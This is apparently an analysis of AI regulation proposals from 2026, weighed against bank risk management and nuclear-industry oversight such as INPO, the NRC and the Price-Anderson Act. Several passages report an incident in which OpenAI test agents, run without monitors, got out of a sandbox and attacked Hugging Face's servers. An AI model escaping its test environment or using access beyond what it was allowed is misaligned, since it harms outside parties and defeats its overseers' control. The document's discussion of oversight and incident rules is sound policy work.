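The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large commercial developers to stop their models and cut off users after a serious incident. It would also require these developers to be able to do so. A company could appeal, but an appeal to the Secretary would not suspend the order, and a company that defied it could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

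The bill's definition of an incident may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began in a structured test and the definition covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack otherwise seems to fit well, since the definition includes a model pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend and sets no minimum amount of damage.

There is a good reason for some exception, because testers deliberately try to make models resist shutdown or hide what they can do. If companies had to report each success as an incident within 15 days, they might run fewer tests or easier ones.

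The bill's wording leaves room for argument about whether the exception still applies when a test goes wrong. The bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, so an attack on another company's servers arguably no longer qualifies. But it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the run was still a test when the agents got out. A better exception would cover what a model does inside the test environment but not what it does to anyone outside.

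A second difficulty is that the bill might not cover unreleased models. It applies to a company that makes "such technology" available to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it, and a court might decide that this excludes a research model that no customer has used. The bill also exempts anyone who operates a model only for academic or other non-commercial purposes, whereas the rules on dangerous pathogens apply to both universities and companies.

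These gaps may be accidental. The draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters could not have had that incident in mind. On August 6 Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) cited AI agents' attacks on other companies as a reason to pass the bill this year, although its current wording might not cover them. The bill was still a proposal in October, when Frazier (2026) objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers had not made clear who should use such a switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified.

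### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In July, Dario Amodei called for a federal agency that could block a model's release, comparing it to the regulator that decides whether an aircraft may fly. Axios contrasts this with two rivals' proposals. Demis Hassabis prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and Sam Altman wants an international forum led by the United States.

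Amodei's November proposals, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would regulate research and internal use, where OpenAI's incident began, as well as the release of models. They include the power to block risky training, the waiting period between models, mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside the companies' laboratories. They stop short of the general pause that about half of American adults want, according to a September poll cited by Frazier.

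Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Companies like Amodei's already have the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to comply, while a start-up would have to acquire them.

The charge is more convincing for some of the proposals than for others. Risk assessments and outside tests have fixed costs that are harder for a small company to bear. A threshold can reduce this problem. ARI's plan, for example, would cover only developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The waiting period might even help smaller rivals, since it would delay whoever had just built the strongest model and give the others time to catch up.

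A power to block training would also need firm limits, given how freely the administration seems to have used its informal veto. ARI proposes an emergency order that could immediately halt development, internal use or release. It would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits are a sensible check on political misuse, but such evidence may be hard to find before a model exists.

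Officials might also depend on the company for evidence because, as ARI acknowledges, developers have the deepest technical expertise. An agency that relied on Anthropic or OpenAI to tell it which training runs were dangerous would be easy to capture, even if it had strong legal powers. ARI would therefore have government examiners test models and inspect safety practices themselves from the start. It would let private firms take over part of the work only once enough were qualified, and the government would always do some of the examinations in each area of risk.

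## Does the way banks govern risk fit AI developers better?

Large banks already have government examiners working inside them, much as ARI proposes for AI developers. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase. One of the bank's investment units still lost more than $6 billion that year.

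In some ways banks resemble AI developers more than laboratories do. Like AI developers, banks compete for customers, launch products quickly, and can harm people on another continent without anything physical escaping. Regulators have had decades to build rules for such companies, and the example of a single trade shows how those rules work together.

### One risky trade

Most banks use the three lines model to divide the work of managing a risk, such as a trader's purchase of $500 million of corporate bonds. The people who run a business are responsible for its risks, a separate risk department helps and challenges them, and internal auditors check on both.

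The head of the trading desk decides whether the likely profit is worth the risk. The risk department then compares the trade with the desk's limit, which it may express as value at risk, the loss that the desk should exceed on only one trading day in 100. If the limit is $25 million, existing positions use $18 million and the bonds would add $10 million, the total is $3 million too high, and the trader has to buy fewer bonds or sell other investments. Real calculations don't simply add the amounts, because investments rarely all fall on the same day.

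This check is reliable only if its formula is accurate, so specialists who did not build the formula compare its results with actual losses. If the formula gives a figure that losses should exceed on one day in 100, they should exceed it two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. If they exceed it ten or more times, the formula is presumed too optimistic under international rules, and the bank must hold more capital.

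Capital is money that shareholders have put into the bank or left there, which the bank does not have to repay. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $90 billion of debts has $10 billion of capital, so it can lose that much before it owes more than it owns. If regulators require capital worth 8% of the bonds, the trade ties up $40 million.

Supervisors also run stress tests, which estimate what each bank would lose in a severe recession. If the bonds fell by 15%, the bank would lose $75 million, nearly twice the capital it holds against them. One trade would not bankrupt a large bank, but a bank that would run short of capital overall in the test scenario has to raise more or pay its shareholders less. In 2009 US regulators tested 19 large banking companies and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total.

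Later, internal auditors may check whether the desk and the risk department followed the bank's rules. The auditors report to the board of directors, so managers on the desk or in the risk department can't suppress the findings. Government examiners can read the auditors' reports, inspect the trading records and order the bank to fix any problems they find.

### One model release

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) adapts the internal part of this system to AI companies. Under the proposal, the research lead or product manager in charge of a new model would also be responsible for its risks. Their team would run the capability evaluations, estimate how likely and how serious each kind of harm is, and add safeguards. One executive, such as the chief technology officer, would have overall responsibility. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between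 executives, because each may leave the problem to the others.

A risk team under a chief risk officer would help with this work and challenge it. It might ask whether the evaluations would detect a dangerous ability, or whether anyone had tried to get around the safeguards. The chief risk officer would report to both the chief executive and a board committee. Schuett would rather not give this job to a company's existing safety, ethics or policy teams, since they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk.

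Internal auditors would then examine how well everyone else had done. They could interview researchers, sit in on meetings, or hire outsiders to attack the model to see whether the developers had missed anything. They would report to the board, whose members work part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives tell them. The board could pressure the executives or, as a last resort, replace the chief executive.

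When Schuett wrote, big technology companies had internal auditors who mostly ignored AI's risks to society, and research companies such as OpenAI usually had no internal auditors. Schuett's proposal would take fewer resources than most of the laboratory practices developers might borrow, and it would not require anyone to stop work for months.

A separate risk department might have helped at OpenAI in July 2026, because OpenAI could have required someone outside the testing team to agree before the cyber tests resumed on July 7. But that person would have needed to know about the agents' message board, which the leaders of OpenAI's response did not know about. Schuett notes a similar criticism from other industries, that a risk department may not realize it sees only what the business chooses to show it.

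### Evidence that risk controls work

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. Its effect is hard to study partly because almost every bank uses it, leaving few for comparison. In a 2021 survey of audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions reported using the model. A smaller survey of 37 audit chiefs in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. These perceptions are weak evidence, especially because auditors had just told the managers of audited units to improve.

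The best evidence concerns banks' risk departments. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score depended on factors such as whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met.

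Ellul and Yerramilli measured a company's tail risk as its average stock-market loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share performance during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

A cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, so the score may partly measure existing caution. The two economists used several statistical methods to allow for this, but nobody assigned risk officers to banks at random. In addition, tail risk measures shareholders' losses, which can be much smaller than what a failing bank costs everyone else. AI developers can still take a specific lesson about pay from the study. A head of safety who earns a small fraction of what the head of product earns probably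 has less power to delay a launch.

### Three failures at banks with risk departments

JPMorgan's loss in 2012 began in the office that invested the bank's spare deposits. Its traders had built up large positions in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In January the positions were large enough to break the limit on value at risk. At the end of that month the bank switched to a new formula for value at risk, which cut the office's reported risk by about half, and the positions then grew.

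The bank's model reviewers had approved the formula in a hurry. Staff ran it by copying figures between spreadsheets, and one step divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change by the average (105) gives 9.5%, but dividing it by the sum (210) gives 4.8%. The mistake made the market look half as volatile as it was.

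Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. The bank reported breaches to the OCC, whose examiners did not follow up. JPMorgan still made a record profit of about $21 billion that year. The bank's managers and the OCC's examiners failed, but its earnings and capital protected depositors from the consequences.

Anyone who checks risk should worry when a bank or AI developer replaces a measure soon after exceeding it. When Anthropic reworded its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, an independent risk department could have applied both versions to the same model and told the board whether the results differed.

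Credit Suisse's 2021 loss was simpler because its staff could see much of the danger. Archegos, a firm that invested one man's fortune, had borrowed heavily to bet on a handful of stocks and repeatedly exceeded the bank's limits. Risk staff wanted it to put up more money as security, but the business side let the client put off the discussion for weeks. When the stocks fell, Archegos could not pay, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on a client that had brought in less than $20 million in revenue the year before.

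A law firm hired by the bank's board blamed both the business and the risk department. It found that people had failed to act on what they knew, but it found no fraud. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, which also dealt with Archegos, sold quickly and lost little or nothing. All these banks had risk departments, which supports Schuett's view that how a company carries out the three lines model matters more than whether it adopts the model.

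Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, while rates were rising. When an internal model showed that the bank had broken its limit on interest-rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. The Federal Reserve's stress tests did not yet cover the bank. The tests might not have helped much, since the main scenario that year assumed falling rates.

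Supervisors had seen many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but were slow to force it to act, and 31 of their findings were still open when it failed. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning when California's regulator closed the bank. An examiner who gives a company several months to fix a problem assumes that it won't cause serious harm in the meantime. That assumption may be even less safe with AI agents that found a new way onto the internet within about a day.

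### New guidance on checking models

For 15 years, the standard American reference on independent checking was the Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand a model, have no stake in it and have enough authority to get it changed. "Model" here mostly means a calculation, such as the one that estimates value at risk. Effective challenge would understandably appeal to someone designing checks for an AI company.

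The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) on April 17, replaces the old letter and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG (2026) adds that regulators will still object if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

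The new guidance also leaves out the systems that frontier developers make. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, it excludes generative AI and AI agents but still covers other kinds of AI. The regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use the excluded systems. Independent checking is still a good idea for AI developers, but they cannot adopt the current American rules for banks unchanged.

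### Banks and the five conditions

| Condition | Banks | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradable beforehand | Usually, from long records of losses, though lenders badly misjudged mortgages before 2008 | Poorly, because tests of abilities say little about eventual harm |
| Stays in place | No: losses spread through loans, contracts and panic | No: copies spread, and agents can act on other people's computers |
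| Harm shared by those who do the work | Partly, through jobs, pay and shares | Partly, through jobs, shares and reputation |
| Affordable to stop | Yes for most single trades, seldom for a whole line of business | Yes for most single tests, seldom for a long pause in building better models |
| Stoppable from outside | Yes: regulators can limit a bank's growth, remove its managers or close it | Only in part, mostly through control over sales |

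Banks therefore fail some of the same conditions as AI developers. The similarity is especially clear in how competition affects them. In July 2007 Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, said of lending for corporate takeovers that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He left that November, after the bank announced huge losses on mortgages. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is more careful, but it rests on a similar fear of being the only one to stop.

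Regulators deal with this by setting minimum capital for all large banks. A bank still gives up some profit by holding more capital, but so do its main rivals. A common rule like this is probably the most useful thing AI regulators could take from banking. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period would work much the same way.

Regulators can also limit the growth of a single badly run bank. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. It lifted the limit in 2025, once it was satisfied with the bank's controls. In the meantime, Wells Fargo could keep serving customers and had a strong reason to improve. A regulator could similarly let an AI developer keep selling its current models but bar it from training a larger one until it had fixed its security,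 which would be much easier on the company than a complete stop.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to estimating how much risk there is. Banks have recorded defaults and market prices for generations, so they can check a forecast against thousands of results. A developer might have a few dozen serious incidents to learn from, most of them involving models it has already replaced. Even banks' long records can mislead them. Before 2008, many lenders relied on decades of data in which American house prices had hardly ever fallen nationwide.

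Banks can also express very different dangers in dollars. A risk department can add a possible $10 million loss on bonds to a possible $5 million loss on currencies and compare the total with a limit. An AI developer has no such unit for combining a slightly higher chance that a model helps a terrorist with a slightly higher chance that it escapes from a test. AI rules usually substitute the number of computing operations used in training, which is easy to count but doesn't measure the harm that may follow.

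Without a unit for measuring risk, it is hard to say how much "capital" an AI developer should hold. Regulators could require developers to set aside money or buy insurance, which would help victims like Hugging Face. But financial reserves suit banks because a bank's losses are mostly money, and they could not make up for deaths from an engineered virus.

A bank in trouble can also borrow from the central bank, which can create the money it lends. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve offered other banks emergency loans, and the government guaranteed all of the failed bank's deposits, including those too large for ordinary insurance. When Credit Suisse was near collapse the same month, the Swiss central bank lent it tens of billions of francs while the authorities arranged its sale to UBS. This support can limit the damage when bank supervisors make mistakes. An AI supervisor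 would have no comparable support after a catastrophe, so it would need to intervene earlier and on weaker evidence.

### A financial-style regulator for AI

Most of the American proposals in 2026 to copy financial regulation were modeled on the regulation of brokers, not banks. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization, a private body funded by its industry that makes and enforces rules for its members. It oversees more than 3,000 firms that trade securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve its rules. Brokers must be members to do business, and FINRA can fine them or ban them for life.

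In April 2026, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed an AI version in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. He argued that developers would have less reason to cut corners on safety if they all had to belong to one body, because its rules would bind their rivals too. Congress could also exempt their cooperation from antitrust law, which might otherwise treat an agreement to delay models as an illegal restriction on competition.

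Thomas expects such a body to know more and move faster than an ordinary agency. FINRA has a budget of about $1.3 billion, funded by industry fees. Minor changes to its rules can take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. An AI body could update its tests the same way. It could also pay engineers market salaries, which Thomas later estimated at roughly $1 million a year. Congress would be unlikely to allow that for civil servants.

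Demis Hassabis published a similar plan on July 14. Developers would send their most capable models to an industry-funded body for testing about 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and could become a condition of selling in the United States once the tests had been shown to work. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists an unusual range of people who welcomed the idea, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, David Sacks and Microsoft's chief executive.

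Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would answer to the SEC. Claims Journal carried the report in *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which said White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan. Anthropic and OpenAI both thought the government's recent interventions were excessive, which gave developers a reason to want more predictable oversight.

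Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, filled in many of the details on July 30.

| | Thomas's July design | Hassabis's plan | Treasury-backed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | An agency built from part of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | The federal government | The SEC |
| Who pays | Companies that supply computing power, which would pass on the cost | Leading AI companies | Unclear in July |
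| What it would examine | Training, internal use, release and later monitoring | Models before release | Unclear in July |

What each body would examine matters most for models like OpenAI's unreleased research model, which a test 30 days before release would have missed. Under Thomas's design, examiners could audit how a company trains its models, and even internal models would have to pass safety tests before staff could use them.

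FINRA is an odd example in one respect, because much of its work is to stop brokers from cheating or misleading their customers. The harms Thomas wants to prevent, such as biological attacks and loss of control over AI agents, are more like the failures bank supervisors try to prevent, which spread to everyone else. But he borrows mainly FINRA's legal structure, and Congress has used similar structures for futures trading, the electric grid and horse racing.

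### Independence, access and measurement

Many critics doubt that an industry-funded body would be strict. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thought its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. A consultancy found that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. The consultancy advises law firms that handle investment disputes, so it may be inclined to find fault, but it based its count on public records.

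*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares the plan with credit ratings before 2008, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that graded them. Its three writers, two of them former senior AI officials in the US government, would keep AI companies' money out of decisions about what counts as safe. The companies could pay for shared testing tools, while research institutes and civil-rights groups ran the evaluations.

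Thomas relies more on the board. In the July design, independent members have a majority of two or three seats and developers elect the industry's representatives, whereas the April version gave each company its own seat. He also points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies, so a private board might resist political pressure better than a new agency would. The way the administration has used its informal veto over models makes this a serious argument.

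But FINRA's board shows how such a safeguard can weaken. In the 1990s, Nasdaq dealers were found to be avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit on each trade high. The SEC concluded in 1996 that dealers had too much influence over FINRA's predecessor and required more outside representation. As of April 2026, 10 of the board's 22 to 25 seats were for industry, one was for the chief executive and the rest were for the public, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026).

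On November 2 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public members by one or two seats (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement*, 2026). FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest disappeared when its predecessor sold Nasdaq, and that professional staff make the enforcement decisions. That may be right for brokers, but an AI body with perhaps a dozen member companies, all of them powerful, would need a public majority more than FINRA does, so Congress should write one into law.

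Independent examiners are of little use if they can see only what a company shows them. Nguyen and colleagues note that outside testers currently need each developer's permission, usually given for one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. They want any funding deal to include access to models that companies use internally, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw the funding or the access. Bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, which is one reason to copy them as well as FINRA. But the body would become a target for spies because it would have access to unreleased models from every leading American developer.

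Measurement is the hardest problem. A FINRA examiner can compare a broker's trades with its records and its customers' instructions, but an AI examiner would have to rely on the same unreliable capability evaluations that developers use. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest certifying a company's procedures and continuous monitoring, because a test result may be out of date as soon as the model changes. They would also have the body admit that its early findings were provisional. This is a sensible start, but Credit Suisse also had procedures, so examiners would need to see how staff handled real alarms and missed deadlines.

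Other critics accept a self-regulatory organization only as one part of AI regulation, as Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*. Thomas's proposal already gives the government considerable power, partly because courts do not let a private body make binding rules without official approval. The supervisor could write a rule itself if the industry failed to, and could punish a developer directly. It is still debatable whether that would satisfy the courts. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a paper on the question by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier.

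The White House circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization. The draft had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September the president and six companies signed their voluntary accord instead. Thomas thinks the president could start a self-regulatory organization with voluntary membership under existing law and favour its members when buying AI for the government, but only Congress could make membership compulsory. Congress had not done so as of early December 2026.

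## Does the way nuclear and electric utilities govern risk fit better?

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By the end of that year, American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a self-regulatory body, without waiting for Congress to create one. The utilities inspect one another through INPO, and every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO appeals as a model for AI developers because no law compels them to join such a body, but it has always relied on government licences, calculations of each plant's risk, resident inspectors and a shared insurance scheme.

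### A licence for a fixed design

Running a commercial reactor in the United States requires permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On the older of the two main routes, a company first gets a construction permit and later applies for an operating licence. The reactor developer TerraPower received its construction permit in March 2026, began building in April and plans to apply for its operating licence by March 2028, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

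The NRC can also certify a standard design, so that the utilities ordering it do not each have to argue the same safety questions. POWER's *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification* (2026) reports that in October the commission renewed its certification of Westinghouse's AP1000 design.

The owner of a running nuclear plant can make small changes without the NRC's approval, but needs it for any change that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or severity of an accident. Inspectors therefore know that the plant they are inspecting is the one the NRC reviewed, apart from the changes on record.

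Years of review make sense for a reactor that will run for 40 years or more. AI developers can replace a leading model within a few months, so a review at the NRC's pace would end long after customers had switched to newer models. Even the nuclear industry finds the pace too slow. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July to rewrite the licensing rules.

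The rule about changes would be easier for AI developers to copy. A developer could list the changes that require a new review, such as giving agents access to the internet or letting them run unsupervised for longer. The hard part would be deciding whether a new model counts as a minimal change.

### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a plant is likely to have a serious accident. They start with something that could go wrong, then work out the chance that each safety system fails to stop it. The result is an event tree, which branches wherever a system can work or fail.

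A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Suppose a plant has two diesel generators to run its cooling pumps if the grid fails, and one pump that runs on steam until its batteries run out. This example uses invented figures but the real method.

| What goes wrong | Chance | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| The grid fails | Once in 25 years | 0.04 |
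| Both generators fail as well | 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400 | 0.0001 |
| The steam pump then fails, and the core is damaged | 1/10 | 0.00001 |
| The steam pump works, but staff don't restore power in time, and the core is damaged | 9/10 × 1/10 | 0.000009 |

The last two rows add up to 0.000019 a year, or about once in 53,000 years. The NRC's goal is for core damage at any one reactor to happen no more than once in 10,000 years. This kind of accident alone would use up about a fifth of that allowance, and analysts still have to add fires, broken pipes and the other causes on their list.

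The calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. Suppose a single cause, such as a flood, also has a 1 in 100 chance of disabling both. The chance of losing both then rises from 0.25% to about 1.25%, and the expected frequency of core damage rises to once in 10,500 years, which uses almost the whole allowance. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami disabled nearly all the plant's emergency generators together.

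The goal is also less reassuring for a whole industry than for one plant. If all 94 operating US reactors were exactly at the limit, core damage would occur at one of them about once a century on average.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered whether AI developers could set limits of this kind. They suggest that a company decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which abilities would push a model past that level, and use those abilities as its thresholds. They advise against basing a decision on the risk estimate alone, because AI risk estimates are still very unreliable and a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates.

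Part of the difference is that plants have logged pump and generator failures for decades, whereas a developer may have used a particular monitor for only a few months.

An event tree can still be useful without numbers. OpenAI ran its July tests without monitors or hacking filters, and an event tree would have shown that there was little else to stop an agent that got out of the sandbox from reaching a stranger's server.

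### Inspectors who stay at the plant

At least two NRC inspectors work full time at every operating plant. *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, by the industry's lobbying group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, says these inspectors have unfettered access. Dario Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside AI companies would create a similar arrangement.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Adopts Leaner, More Risk-Focused Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) announced in March that routine inspection hours would fall by an estimated 38%. That figure includes cuts from 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections, according to the commission's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The commission justifies the reduction by saying that plants perform better than they did in 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. The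 Nuclear Energy Institute says more than 1,200 hours of inspection a year will remain.

Inspections have costs that a safety agency can overlook. Ho Nieh, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), once worked for a nuclear utility. At a conference recorded in the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), he recalled finding that the utility had planned nearly a million dollars' worth of work only because inspectors had asked some questions, even though they had not found a violation. Nieh thought the money could have gone to making equipment more reliable.

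But a good record is a weaker reason to cut inspections if the inspections helped produce it. The NRC is also relying more on the industry to check itself, which makes INPO's work more important.

### How INPO inspects its own members

INPO has about 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive. Teams that include engineers from other utilities visit a plant, watch people work and compare what they see with INPO's standards. If they find a serious gap, INPO records it and its causes and follows up until the plant has dealt with it.

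Between visits, INPO monitors data that all its members report in the same form. It sorts plants into four categories, and just under 70% are in the one that needs the least attention. INPO also circulates reports on accidents and near misses, with recommendations for other plants, and accredits the utilities' training programmes. Five people decide whether to renew an accreditation, and three must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

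The NRC checks whether a plant meets the legal minimum, while INPO asks for more. Michael King, the NRC's top staff official, said at the March conference that INPO had sometimes noticed a decline at a plant that still met every NRC requirement.

Utilities accept this partly because of Three Mile Island. The public blamed the whole industry, and utilities realized that an accident at the worst plant could close the best ones. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) also credits the strong leadership of William Lee of Duke Power and the founders' insistence that every utility join. James Ellis ran INPO from 2005 to 2012, so he knows the institution well but is hardly neutral.

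INPO also gives each plant a numerical grade. The grades are not public, but chief executives see their own and have seen one another's at INPO's annual conference. A bad grade that the heads of other nuclear utilities can see is much harder for an executive to ignore than a junior inspector.

Insurance makes INPO membership less voluntary than it looks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to pay for cleanup after an accident. Only one insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, currently offers it. That insurer is a mutual owned by the utilities, and its members have to join INPO, according to Trout (2024) in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. A utility that left INPO could therefore have trouble keeping its licence.

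The regulator matters for the same reason. In March 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years without getting its managers to change. INPO then took the unusual step of appealing directly to the company's board, and the chief executive and his deputy left. Trout cites INPO's part in removing utility executives as evidence of its power. This case is at least as good evidence of the limits of peer pressure, because the managers had resisted INPO's criticism until the NRC closed their plant.

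### Evidence that INPO works

In 1980 US reactors produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. Since the early 2000s the figure has been around 90%, and no American plant has had another meltdown. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

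Fewer shutdowns also save money. Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Members therefore have more reason to support INPO than they would a body that only slowed them down. An AI safety body might have some of the same appeal if it made agents more reliable for paying customers, but companies would have less financial reason to support its work on dangers that customers never notice.

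Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience and better training simulators. No comparable group of American plants stayed outside INPO. Even Ellis warned that self-regulation is neither perfect nor sufficient.

### What everyone missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had been leaking through a crack for years and had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressure. If it had burst, the plant's emergency cooling would have been needed to prevent a meltdown.

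The NRC knew that plants of this type could develop such cracks and had asked for inspections by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its planned spring refuelling shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency compromised on a mid-February shutdown.

It based that decision partly on a risk assessment. A 2004 GAO report on the case, reprinted in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing, concluded that the assessment had underestimated the danger. Even the underestimated risk was higher than the NRC would normally accept.

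Several layers of oversight missed the corrosion, including the resident inspectors and INPO's teams, although a photograph from 2000 shows rust-red deposits on the lid. The NRC had considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it had less reason to look closely. All of them also depended on what the company told them. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and it paid $28 million in 2006 to settle the criminal case.

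The plant stayed closed for two years, and repairs and replacement power cost about $600 million. So even in an industry with few direct competitors, a company may delay a safety shutdown that would cost it money. INPO responded with a set of principles on safety culture.

Davis-Besse is a strong argument against giving AI developers lighter oversight on the basis of good reports they wrote themselves. It also raises doubts about the NRC's 2026 cuts, which are based on good performance. Each plant will still have two full-time inspectors on site, as Davis-Besse did.

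### Every owner pays for one plant's accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out who pays if an accident harms the public. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor.

Suppose an accident causes $2 billion of damage. The site's own insurance pays the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme split the remaining $1.5 billion, at about $15.8 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors would owe about $158 million for an accident at another company's plant.

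The scheme can raise at most about $16.3 billion for one accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). This consists of the site's insurance, $158 million from each of the 95 reactors, and a possible 5% surcharge. Since no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

No accident has yet required money from the shared layer. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They had money ready for families' living expenses by the time the governor advised pregnant women and parents of young children to leave.

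The limit protects owners as well as victims. If damage exceeds it, Congress has to decide whether anyone will pay the rest. Fukushima caused more than $90 billion of damage, but the limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics therefore call the act a subsidy. Supporters reply that it would pay victims faster and more reliably than ordinary lawsuits would.

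The owner at fault pays no more per reactor into the shared layer than everyone else. An owner with a single reactor would bear only about 1% of that part of the damage and so, by the earlier reasoning about care and exposure, would have little reason to prevent it. But the owner would also lose the reactor, which is a powerful reason to be careful. The shared layer gives each owner a further reason to worry about how the others run their plants, and INPO gives them a way to influence this.

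### When one utility's mistake spreads

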